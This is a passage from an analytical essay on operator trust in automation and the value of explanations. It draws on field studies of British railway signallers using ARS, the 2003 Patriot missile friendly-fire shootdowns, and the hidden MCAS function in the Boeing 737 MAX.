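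Signallers rarely switch ARS off altogether. They can set a route before ARS does, take a single train out of its control, or turn it off in one part of their area. Most often they place an electronic marker called a "reminder" on a signal to stop ARS from setting a route there. Reminders are meant to protect people working on the track. Balfe warns that if signallers get used to placing and removing them just to manage traffic, they may remove one that is protecting somebody.

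Apart from that risk, a bad decision by ARS usually causes delays rather than deaths. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks conflicting routes whether a person or a computer requests them. Signallers told Balfe that they trusted the interlocking completely, but few would say the same of ARS.

ARS is highly reliable only in a limited sense. The equipment rarely fails, and signallers agree that it performs well when trains run normally, but they regularly see it make poor choices, especially during disruption. A former signaller with long experience of ARS estimated that it does what it should 85–95% of the time. Studying ARS can therefore show what people learn about a system when they often see its errors and nobody explains them, but not how people supervise a system whose errors they almost never see.

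### Watching signallers at work

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared what signallers did with what they thought of ARS. They observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They made three observations at each workstation, 24 in total, and observed three of the men twice because they happened to be on duty again. Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6 pm, so that signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly the same timetable.

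Every five seconds, the observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", meaning anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. Each observation produced 1,080 records. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
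|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

At one centre, signallers also spent some time operating level crossings by camera. Nobody left a workstation for longer than 2 minutes 55 seconds. Signallers sometimes sat forward and watched closely, often just before or after intervening, and at other times sat back and kept a general eye on the screens. The researchers suggest that experienced operators switch between the two to save effort. Bainbridge's worry about long, uneventful watches may therefore apply less to signallers, who see a changing scene and often have reason to act.

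### Understanding and intervention

Balfe and colleagues examined whether signallers' opinions of ARS were related to their behaviour. They compared signallers at the same workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for monitoring, intervention and quiet time. After they excluded repeat observations and two sessions with significant disruption, 19 signallers remained, eight in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group.

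The two groups gave significantly different answers to seven of the 19 statements. The table shows all 21 signallers' average answers from Balfe's thesis, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement, in short | Average | Signallers who intervened least |
|---|---|---|
| Performs well in normal running | 4.57 | No significant difference |
| I understand how it works | 4.10 | Agreed more |
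| It is easy to understand what it does | 3.52 | No significant difference |
| I can rely on it to function properly | 3.33 | Agreed more |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | 3.10 | Agreed more |
| It gives explicit information on its intentions | 3.05 | Agreed more |
| I feel sure it will cope, even without reason to expect so | 3.05 | Agreed more |
| I trust it | 2.90 | Agreed more |
| It is very unpredictable | 2.62 | Agreed less |
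| It signals trains as competently as a signaller | 2.29 | No significant difference |
| Performs well in disruption | 1.67 | No significant difference |

Signallers who rarely intervened thought they better understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, but they did not rate its competence significantly higher. Although laboratory studies had found that trust depends mainly on reliability and competence, Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may be more relevant in real safety-critical systems. They suggest that the machine's competence may matter less to professionals because rigorous training has made them competent themselves.

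If they are right, once a system is good enough to be in service, differences in how people use it depend less on how good they think it is than on how well they think they understand it. That would be a gap in the argument that a reliable system needs no explanation.

### How far the comparison can go

The study was not well suited to comparing how signallers' understanding of ARS and the system's competence affect intervention. In a laboratory, researchers can give one group a good machine and another a bad one, and measure how much the difference affects trust. This study compared signallers at the same workstation, who all used the same ARS with the same faults. The system's competence hardly varied within each comparison, so it could not explain why one signaller intervened more than another. Its faults may still be the main reason they all intervene. If ARS handled disruption well,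 every signaller might leave it alone more often, whatever they understood about it.

The claim that understanding was the strongest dimension rests mainly on a count of significant results. The groups differed significantly on two of the three statements about understanding, and on the three combined, but on none of the three about competence. The researchers did not test whether the gap in understanding was larger than the gap in competence. The questionnaire also had only one statement about feedback, and the groups differed significantly on that one too.

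With 13 people in the main comparison, one or two unusual signallers could have changed the result. One of the 19 chose not to use ARS during his session, so he had to set every route by hand, which counted as intervening. The researchers also judged each person's habits from a single session. They observed one man twice at the same workstation, on two days when trains were reportedly running smoothly. He intervened far more on one day than on the other, and they could not explain why.

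The study also made many comparisons, testing 19 statements for each of three activities, or 57 tests in all. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant even if opinions were unrelated to behaviour. Nine were significant, seven for intervention and two for quiet time, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. But a strict correction for 57 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.09%, and none of the nine results meets it. The clearest, on understanding how ARS works, has a p-value of about 1.6%.

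The seven results are also not independent, since someone who likes ARS will probably answer many of the questions favourably. The answers about feedback suggest that this happened. ARS does not display its intentions, and signallers at the same workstation could get the same information from it. Yet those who intervened least were more likely to agree that it gives explicit information about what it intends to do. Their answers about understanding may also partly reflect their liking for ARS.

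### What causes what

If the link is real, understanding may lead signallers to intervene less, because signallers who can see that ARS is about to make a sound choice have no reason to pre-empt it. Balfe's interviews support this. She spoke to eight working signallers and two former ones, and analysed older recordings of signallers at work. Several described blocking a route because they did not know what ARS would do next. If ARS would have made the right choice, the intervention was wasted effort, and a display of its next move could have prevented it.

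But signallers may also come to understand ARS by leaving it to run. One signaller said that colleagues who kept it switched off would never gain confidence in it. In Edinburgh, managers insisted that reluctant signallers leave it on, and the signallers gradually became better at using it and came to prefer it. Improvements to the programming and timetable data probably helped too.

Signallers had few other ways to learn about ARS. The nine-week course for new recruits did not cover it, so they learned to run their workstations without it and picked up what they could from colleagues. Proper training might have made a large difference, but the field study could not show this because it compared people with different opinions of ARS, not people who had received different explanations. Testing an explanation requires giving it to some operators and not others, as later simulator experiments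 with nuclear crews and drone operators did.

Fear of blame can also keep signallers from intervening. The railway attributes each delay to whoever caused it. One signaller told Balfe that it was better not to step in, because if he stopped ARS from making a stupid move, the delay would count against him. Someone who thinks like this will rarely intervene, however well he understands the system, and telling him why ARS chose a route would not change his reasons.

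### Fewer interventions are not always better

Some interventions are necessary, so Balfe and colleagues' description of interventions as disuse of the automation is too broad. Signallers told them that common reasons for intervening were to deal with late trains, put trains in the right order, bring trains out of a depot, and let two trains share a platform. ARS is not allowed to set routes for shared platforms, so the signaller has to do it. Other interventions may have been unnecessary, as some signallers said they set routes by hand because they did not trust ARS.

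The study recorded how long signallers spent intervening, but not whether their interventions reduced delays. A signaller who placed one reminder at the right moment would have a low intervention time, as would one who failed to notice a problem. One interviewee described a colleague who turned his back on the screens while remarking how fantastic ARS was. ARS then made such a mess of the traffic that he needed the rest of his shift to sort it out. An observer would have recorded very little intervention just before the disruption.

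Balfe measured performance in a simulator with six signallers from London's Liverpool Street centre. Each ran the same half-hour of traffic with ARS, with a simpler system called Auto-routes, and by hand. Auto-routes sends trains along a fixed route and leaves the signaller to choose between trains. Halfway through each run, a disruption closed a platform. Signallers performed best and most consistently with ARS and reported the lowest workload, so switching it off because its explanations are poor would have been a mistake.

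But ARS was not significantly better than Auto-routes on either measure. Six people are too few to show that the two are equally good, and the experiment left out the phone calls that make real disruption so demanding. Still, Balfe recommends that designers consider simpler automation, which people can predict without an explanation. The only interviewee who found ARS very predictable was a signaller whose version just followed the timetable, because nobody had paid to program it for conflicts.

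### Felt and tested understanding

The field study used a questionnaire and measured only felt understanding, which is how well people believe they understand a system. This can differ from tested understanding, which is how well they can predict what the system will do or identify what would make it act differently.

Six signallers disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, but Balfe points out that it must, because it follows fixed rules. The signallers had probably seen it respond differently to situations that looked the same to them, perhaps because a train was slightly later on one day than on the other. One man described such a case and supposed he had missed something. Another was still surprised by ARS after 17 years.

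In the interviews, signallers knew that ARS follows the timetable, but few could say much about how it chooses between conflicting trains. Balfe judged their understanding to be generally quite low, although questionnaire respondents rated "I understand how ARS works" 4.10 out of 5 on average. This does not prove that the respondents were overconfident, because the interviews may have involved different people. The respondents may also have meant that they understood ARS in normal running, which is most of the time.

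Signallers' understanding of ARS would not be hard to test. Most of these centres have a training simulator, and a researcher could pause it as two late trains approach a junction, ask the signaller which one ARS will send first, and then let it run. A signaller who is right in 45 of 50 such cases understands something useful about ARS, regardless of their answers on a questionnaire.

The difference matters because people who feel they understand the automation may be less willing to check it. Signallers with the most quiet time were more likely to find it easy to understand what ARS does, and more likely to be confident that ARS was correct when they were uncertain about one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that people with more understanding of the automation and more faith in it are more content to leave it unmonitored, which could lead to complacency.

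The evidence for this is thin. The groups had seven people each, and the result on understanding only just reached the 5% threshold. Quiet time also included conversations with the observer, and two men talked to her a good deal, so it may partly measure how sociable they were. Nobody recorded which of the doubtful decisions were correct. Deferring to ARS when unsure is not necessarily wrong, since ARS is probably right in normal running, but deferring could be a mistake during disruption.

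Even so, designers of explanations should take the possibility seriously. Suppose a new screen gives a plausible reason for every route. Signallers might intervene less and say they understand ARS better, and both would look like good signs in a study like this one. But if they were no better at predicting what ARS does, the screen might only have made them less likely to correct ARS's mistakes.

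### Showing signallers the plan

Balfe drew up 12 principles for automation, based on earlier research, and used them to make recommendations for future signalling systems. Several of the principles concern what the operator can see and control. The automation should make its analysis and intentions clear, and people should be able to understand it, direct it and act before a problem develops. She also proposed a separate "inhibitor" to hold ARS back, so that signallers could reserve reminders for safety.

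She thought the best remedy for unpredictability would be to display what the automation is going to do. ARS does not decide ahead of time, so designers would have to build a system that makes a plan and keeps to it long enough for the signaller to object.

Researchers in Sweden had proposed a similar approach called control by replanning. The signaller works with a train graph, which shows each train as a line on a chart of time against location. If two lines meet on a single track, the trains will conflict. The signaller can see this well before the trains get there and change the plan, which the automation then carries out. According to Balfe, signallers in the Netherlands already managed disruption by changing the timetable that the automation followed.

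A display like this need not give any reasons. A signaller who sees that a slow freight train will enter the junction ahead of an express can reverse the order without knowing why the computer chose it. He may still want the reason if he suspects that the computer is using information he lacks, or if it keeps making the same bad choice. When ARS makes an unfamiliar mistake, signallers pass on the details so that their colleagues can prevent it next time. Colleagues who know only what happened can watch for it at that junction, but knowing why it happened may also help them recognise other junctions where it could happen.

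Balfe did not test her recommendations, but the industry had begun to act on them by 2010. Network Rail had written a specification that required new automated systems to give more insight into their actions. DeltaRail, the company that develops ARS, had adopted two of her principles, that signallers should be able to see what the system is doing and be able to direct it.

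## Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war

Signallers regularly see ARS make poor choices, which usually just delay a train. The soldiers who operated Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, had learned to trust it, and its errors could kill. In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the operators accepted a wrong classification, which is a clear case of misuse, but most people who have studied the incidents put much of the blame elsewhere.

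### What the crew sees

In each battery, two soldiers sit in a van and watch radar screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and marks it with a symbol showing how it has classified the object. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a response to an identification signal.

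Patriot batteries use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognize friendly aircraft. The battery sends out a radio query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and an encrypted form, Mode 4, also existed. A friendly aircraft with broken equipment will fail to reply, just as an enemy missile would.

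The symbol shows a conclusion without the reasons for it, though some of the evidence was easy to access. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had lived with a Patriot battalion, describes a tab called "track amplification data" that showed, among other things, whether an object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance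 was not to use automatic mode. That mode came into use in the 1991 Gulf War, after Patriot was given the job of intercepting short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

Sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. Hawley (2007), in the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. The difference matters because a crew can check several things in a minute but perhaps only one in ten seconds.

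### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Their missile hit the second Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator instantly.

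The RAF board of inquiry found that the Patriot system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Several things could have contradicted the symbol, but none of them reached the crew:

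- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.
- The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could not use the other common form of identification.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
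- The Tornado's flight path was changing. Had the crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified it.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any more missiles were fired. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

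Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them as a ballistic missile, and the battalion's command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the jet and concluded that the battery was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes an official summary saying that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Riggs's sources, mostly unnamed, say the screen also showed a launch point in Iraq and a point of impact on the second battery.

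The officer directing the engagement then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The Washington Post, by contrast, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Riggs's account, the missiles had been launched before anyone could check the speed data. The missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

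Hawley says the supposed ballistic missile was a false track produced by radar interference. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker for the final approach, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

The symbol for White's lead aircraft also changed to a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That crew had more time. Riggs's sources say its officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first and did not fire.

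According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which may be one reason the accounts differ. The RAF board had the Tornado's accident recorder and wreckage to work from. For the F/A-18, the Army could not fully reconstruct what the operators had seen, so investigators also lacked the explanation they most needed.

### Would a reason on the screen have helped?

If the screen of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had read, "Anti-radiation missile: descending towards radar, no IFF reply," the explanation would have been faithful, and it would probably have made the crew more willing to fire. It would not have included the fact that a friendly aircraft coming in to land could look the same.

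Hawley found that Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests, but this information never got into operator training. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that testers had identified the error that killed the Tornado crew, but nobody had corrected it or trained operators for it. A crew that had practised this case might have used part of the minute they had to see whether the track changed course. Narrower classification criteria would have been better still, because they would have removed the error without relying on the crew to catch it.

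The missing identification signals make a stronger case for an explanation at the console. If the console had displayed "No Mode 4 reply; Mode 1 not tried, no codes loaded", the crew would have learned something about that night that no training course could have covered. They would also have known that the missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The message might still not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have stopped its Mode 1 replies too.

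How much weaker the evidence is depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If missiles never reply, an unanswered query multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 1,000 when one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fails to reply, but by only ten when one in ten fails. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, did not publish a failure rate, but it said Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises. A former head of Pentagon testing told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that joint tests had found communications problems in identifying friends and foes as far back as the early 1990s. Crews needed to know before the war how common these failures were, because they could not learn that from a single unanswered query.

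Explanations cannmake up for poor links to other units, because they can include only what the computer used, and the Tornado battery's computer did not have the wider picture. In the F/A-18 case, the links worked well enough to spread the mistake. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the MIT weapons expert Postol describes how two similar radars could do so. If this happened, the batteries agreed partly because of the fault, and the message "confirmed by two batteries" would have been accurate but would have made matters worse.

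The speed data also might not have exposed the error. The computer would have calculated a speed for an object that did not exist, and that speed might have looked like a missile's. The crew of the battery to the south apparently learned enough from their data to hold fire, but their false track may have been of a different kind.

The soldiers who fired on the F/A-18 knew that some missiles on their screens were not real. Riggs had watched their battalion struggle with false tracks for weeks before the invasion, and once an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" A battery in Jordan had encountered false tracks too, but according to an internal Army briefing, nobody had told units in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. The soldiers therefore did not know what caused them or how to recognise them, and this track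 looked unlike any false one they had seen. If they had known that neighbouring radars could together create a false track, they would have had a reason to distrust the agreement that convinced them, but as far as the published accounts show, nobody could have told them this at the time.

Training and culture made operators less likely to question the system. Hawley quotes the prevailing doctrine as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's investigators criticised "rote drills", and the RAF board found that training had not focused on false alarms. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Soldiers who have practised only the steps leading to a launch are unlikely to stop and read an explanation, even a good one.

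The order to ready the launchers was the only point at which a message on the screen might have changed the outcome by itself. The message could have been "Automatic mode: will fire when launcher is ready," because the officer needed to know what the computer would do next, not why it had identified a missile. Signallers also have difficulty knowing what ARS will do next.

*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews would probably not have reduced the risk much, because the identification problems left them too little time and information. It blames a development process in which soldiers could comment only once the design was nearly finished. The battery that held its fire suggests that judgement could help, but it also had more time, so it is weak evidence against this argument.

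### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board reports that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. No missile caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

Patriot also shot down friendly aircraft very rarely relative to how often they flew. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and lost two aircraft to Patriot, or one per 20,500 sorties. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets in all, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. Only one of the 11 targets was taken for an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado.

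Both figures are correct, and they differ because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, by about 4,000 to one according to the Defense Science Board. The Board says the largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks. In a hypothetical attack with 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, if Patriot engaged every missile and wrongly engaged one friendly flight in 20,500, only about one engagement in 10,000 would be a mistake, and it would be sensible for operators to trust the symbol. In Iraq, the same system with the same error rate per friendly flight was wrong in two of 11 engagements.

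A reliability figure for engagements therefore holds only for a particular mix of traffic. Hawley traces the crews' confidence to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, though other experts dispute that success. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown only that Patriot could hit missiles, not how often it mistook an aircraft for one.

The Patriot case is a problem for the argument that reliability is enough. London, who defends that argument, would restrict a system to tasks and conditions in which people have tested it, and nobody had shown that Patriot's automatic mode was safe in airspace full of friendly aircraft. But this restriction works only if someone notices when the conditions change. Operators can do that only if they know which conditions the system depends on, and they can't learn this from an accuracy figure.

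### The cost of waiting

Crews had good reason to fear hesitating. Intelligence briefings had predicted missiles with chemical warheads around Karbala, and the second battery believed it was about to be hit. In 1991, a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives" in 2003.

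By a rough calculation, firing saves lives on average if the chance that the track is a real missile exceeds 2 in 30, or about 7%. This assumes that a missile that gets through kills 28 people, as at Dhahran, and that a mistaken launch kills a crew of two. Dhahran was unusually deadly, so the true threshold is probably higher. Still, a crew who believed that nine in 11 missile symbols were real would be right to fire at once.

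But the 11 engagements don't include the false symbols that nobody fired at, and Riggs says there were hundreds. If there were 200 false symbols and nine real missiles, only about 4% of the symbols would be real. If each false symbol also put a two-person aircraft at risk, firing at every symbol would lose more lives than it saved. The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The symbols were probably friendly aircraft.

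That restraint would have been dangerous in a large missile raid, when, Hawley warns, operators who trust the automation too little could be overwhelmed. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first. Luckily, there were no more missiles to intercept.

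### Training and control since 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. The RAF's commander recommended an IFF check with each aircraft after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado.

The Army's first attempt to correct the faults seen in Iraq went badly. Hawley and his colleagues observed a 2006 trial of new Patriot software meant to fix many of them, along with a new command post that would bring more people and information to each decision. Crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the trial, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

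By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army accepted that the system is not always right. It had added oversight of decisions to fire, and training included incidents like those of 2003. Instructors also taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. This combines the two kinds of explanation, because soldiers learn beforehand what to doubt and then look for evidence during an engagement. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. Similar errors recurred when tests did not follow the script, and the Air Force still had to authorise every launch.

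Better displays and training also do not guarantee that a crew knows what is around it. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators who found that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

### Was it automation bias?

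Writers on automation bias often cite the Patriot shootdowns. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides the bias into a weak form, in which people do not consult contrary evidence that is readily available, and a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the automated cue anyway. The paper describes the weak form as close to negligence and the strong form as giving up one's own judgement to the machine.

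Jovchevski and colleagues include Patriot among their examples of automation bias, but the Tornado fits neither form well. The crew checked the one source they had, IFF, and the lack of a reply supported the symbol's classification of the aircraft. The F/A-18 could be a weak case if the speed data would have shown the error, but the operators had only seconds to look. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that an error caused by an unreasonable workload falls outside automation bias. They make a similar point about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts sometimes approved a target after a few seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias. By that reasoning, much of the responsibility for the Patriot shootdowns lies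 with the people who set the criteria, the training and the firing procedure.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that add deliberate friction, either by prompting operators to reflect or by giving them reasons to doubt a recommendation. A prompt to reflect does not suit a decision that may take ten seconds. A short reason for doubt, such as "Mode 1 codes not loaded" beside a missile symbol, could work if designers prepared it in advance and crews had practised responding to it. It would have to appear only when something was wrong, because crews would soon ignore warnings that appeared beside every symbol, and a warning beside a real missile could use up the seconds they needed to respond.

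## The hidden flight-control function of the Boeing 737 MAX

Patriot crews at least knew that a computer was classifying the objects on their screens, but when airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, its pilots did not know that one of its functions could push the nose down by itself. Boeing had left this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), out of both the crew manual and the course for pilots moving from older 737s.

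On each of two flights, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Between the accidents, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions for handling the fault. Because these instructions were available to the Ethiopian crew but not to the Lion Air crew, comparing the flights gives a rough test of how much knowledge alone helps.

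### Why Boeing built MCAS and kept it out of sight

Boeing designed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo without the cost of a new airframe. Its larger, more efficient engines did not fit under the wings of the older 737, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing found that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, which lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

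Retraining pilots is expensive, so Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the 737s they already flew. Skraaning and colleagues describe MCAS as a deliberate choice of invisible automation, which works without the operator noticing. Their evidence comes from US congressional hearings. Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure light for an older system that adjusts the stabilizer. Emails show that Boeing also asked to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material, and the FAA agreed. According to the minutes of one meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Skraaning and colleagues think designers may also have wanted to spare pilots more indications about systems they were not expected to deal with, but they admit this is poorly documented.

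### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has two vanes that measure the angle of attack, one on each side of the fuselage. On any flight, only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS, and it used only the vane on its own side. MCAS then worked as follows:

1. It became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the vane's reading exceeded a threshold that depended on speed.
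2. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again if the reading was still too high.

When the angle-of-attack vane works, its reading falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position. If the vane is stuck on a high reading, MCAS keeps moving the stabilizer nose-down again after each correction by the pilot. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully reverse each movement. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 units nose-down each time and the pilot reverses only 2, the stabilizer ends up five units further nose-down after ten cycles, on a scale of about 17.

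Pilots could stop the cycle by moving two cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor, but they then had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. Extending the flaps also stopped MCAS. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing designed the MAX so that this safeguard did not work while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to trim the nose down while the pilot is pulling back. Pilots who relied on their experience of older models would have expected pulling back to work.

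Other systems also use the angle of attack. A false high reading activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and distorts the airspeed and altitude shown on that side of the cockpit. On both accident flights, the pilots therefore received several alarms with a single cause, which they had to work out for themselves.

### Two Lion Air crews with the same fault

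The day before the Lion Air crash, engineers in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left vane. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, found that the replacement read 21 degrees too high and that the installation test had not revealed this.

The captain of the next flight, to Jakarta, had discussed the repair with an engineer. After the stick shaker activated at take-off, he gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. The aircraft repeatedly failed to climb properly, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that it was diving. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. Later he turned it back on, saw the nose drop and turned it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

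The pilots had found the remedy without knowing that MCAS existed, which supports the view that an operator needs to know what to do more than why it works. But the captain's incomplete understanding affected his report after landing. He recorded the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light. He did not record that the cutout switches had been used, or that the stick shaker had activated, which he took to be a result of the airspeed problem. An engineer followed a procedure for the altitude fault that could not have revealed the bad vane, then released the aircraft.

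A working alert would probably have helped more at this point than in the air. Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the vanes differed by ten degrees or more for ten seconds. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. KNKT believes that the crew would most likely have reported the alert and that the maintenance procedure for it would have detected the faulty vane.

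In the cockpit recording, the next morning's crew did not discuss the earlier problems before take-off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, which kept MCAS from acting for almost two minutes. Then the flaps went back up, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

The captain kept restoring the trim while the first officer searched for and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Air traffic control gave them eight heading changes. The captain then handed over the controls, and KNKT's timeline includes no warning to the first officer about the trim. The first officer corrected the next activations only briefly and pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (46 kg) of force, but the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after he took control.

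KNKT notes that the first officer had a record of difficulty handling aircraft. The captain had a response that worked, but he did not know what he was responding to, so he could not easily explain the danger to the first officer. If the pilots had known that MCAS acts only with the flaps up, they would also have had a reason to leave the flaps out and return to the airport.

### What the Ethiopian crew knew

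On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual describing how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. Pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account, found that Ethiopian Airlines had recorded the revision of its manual.

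The captain of flight 302 had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. He had taken the course on how it differed from older 737s in July 2018, before Boeing told pilots about MCAS. The first officer had 361 hours and had qualified in December, after the new instructions came out.

Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane's never went above about 15. The stick shaker activated. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The third attempt worked, and he had the flaps retracted during the 32 seconds the autopilot stayed on. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but it activated four seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

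| Seconds after MCAS first activated | Event | Stabilizer position afterwards (lower is more nose-down) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | First activation | 2.1 |
| 14–16 | Captain trims nose up | 2.3 |
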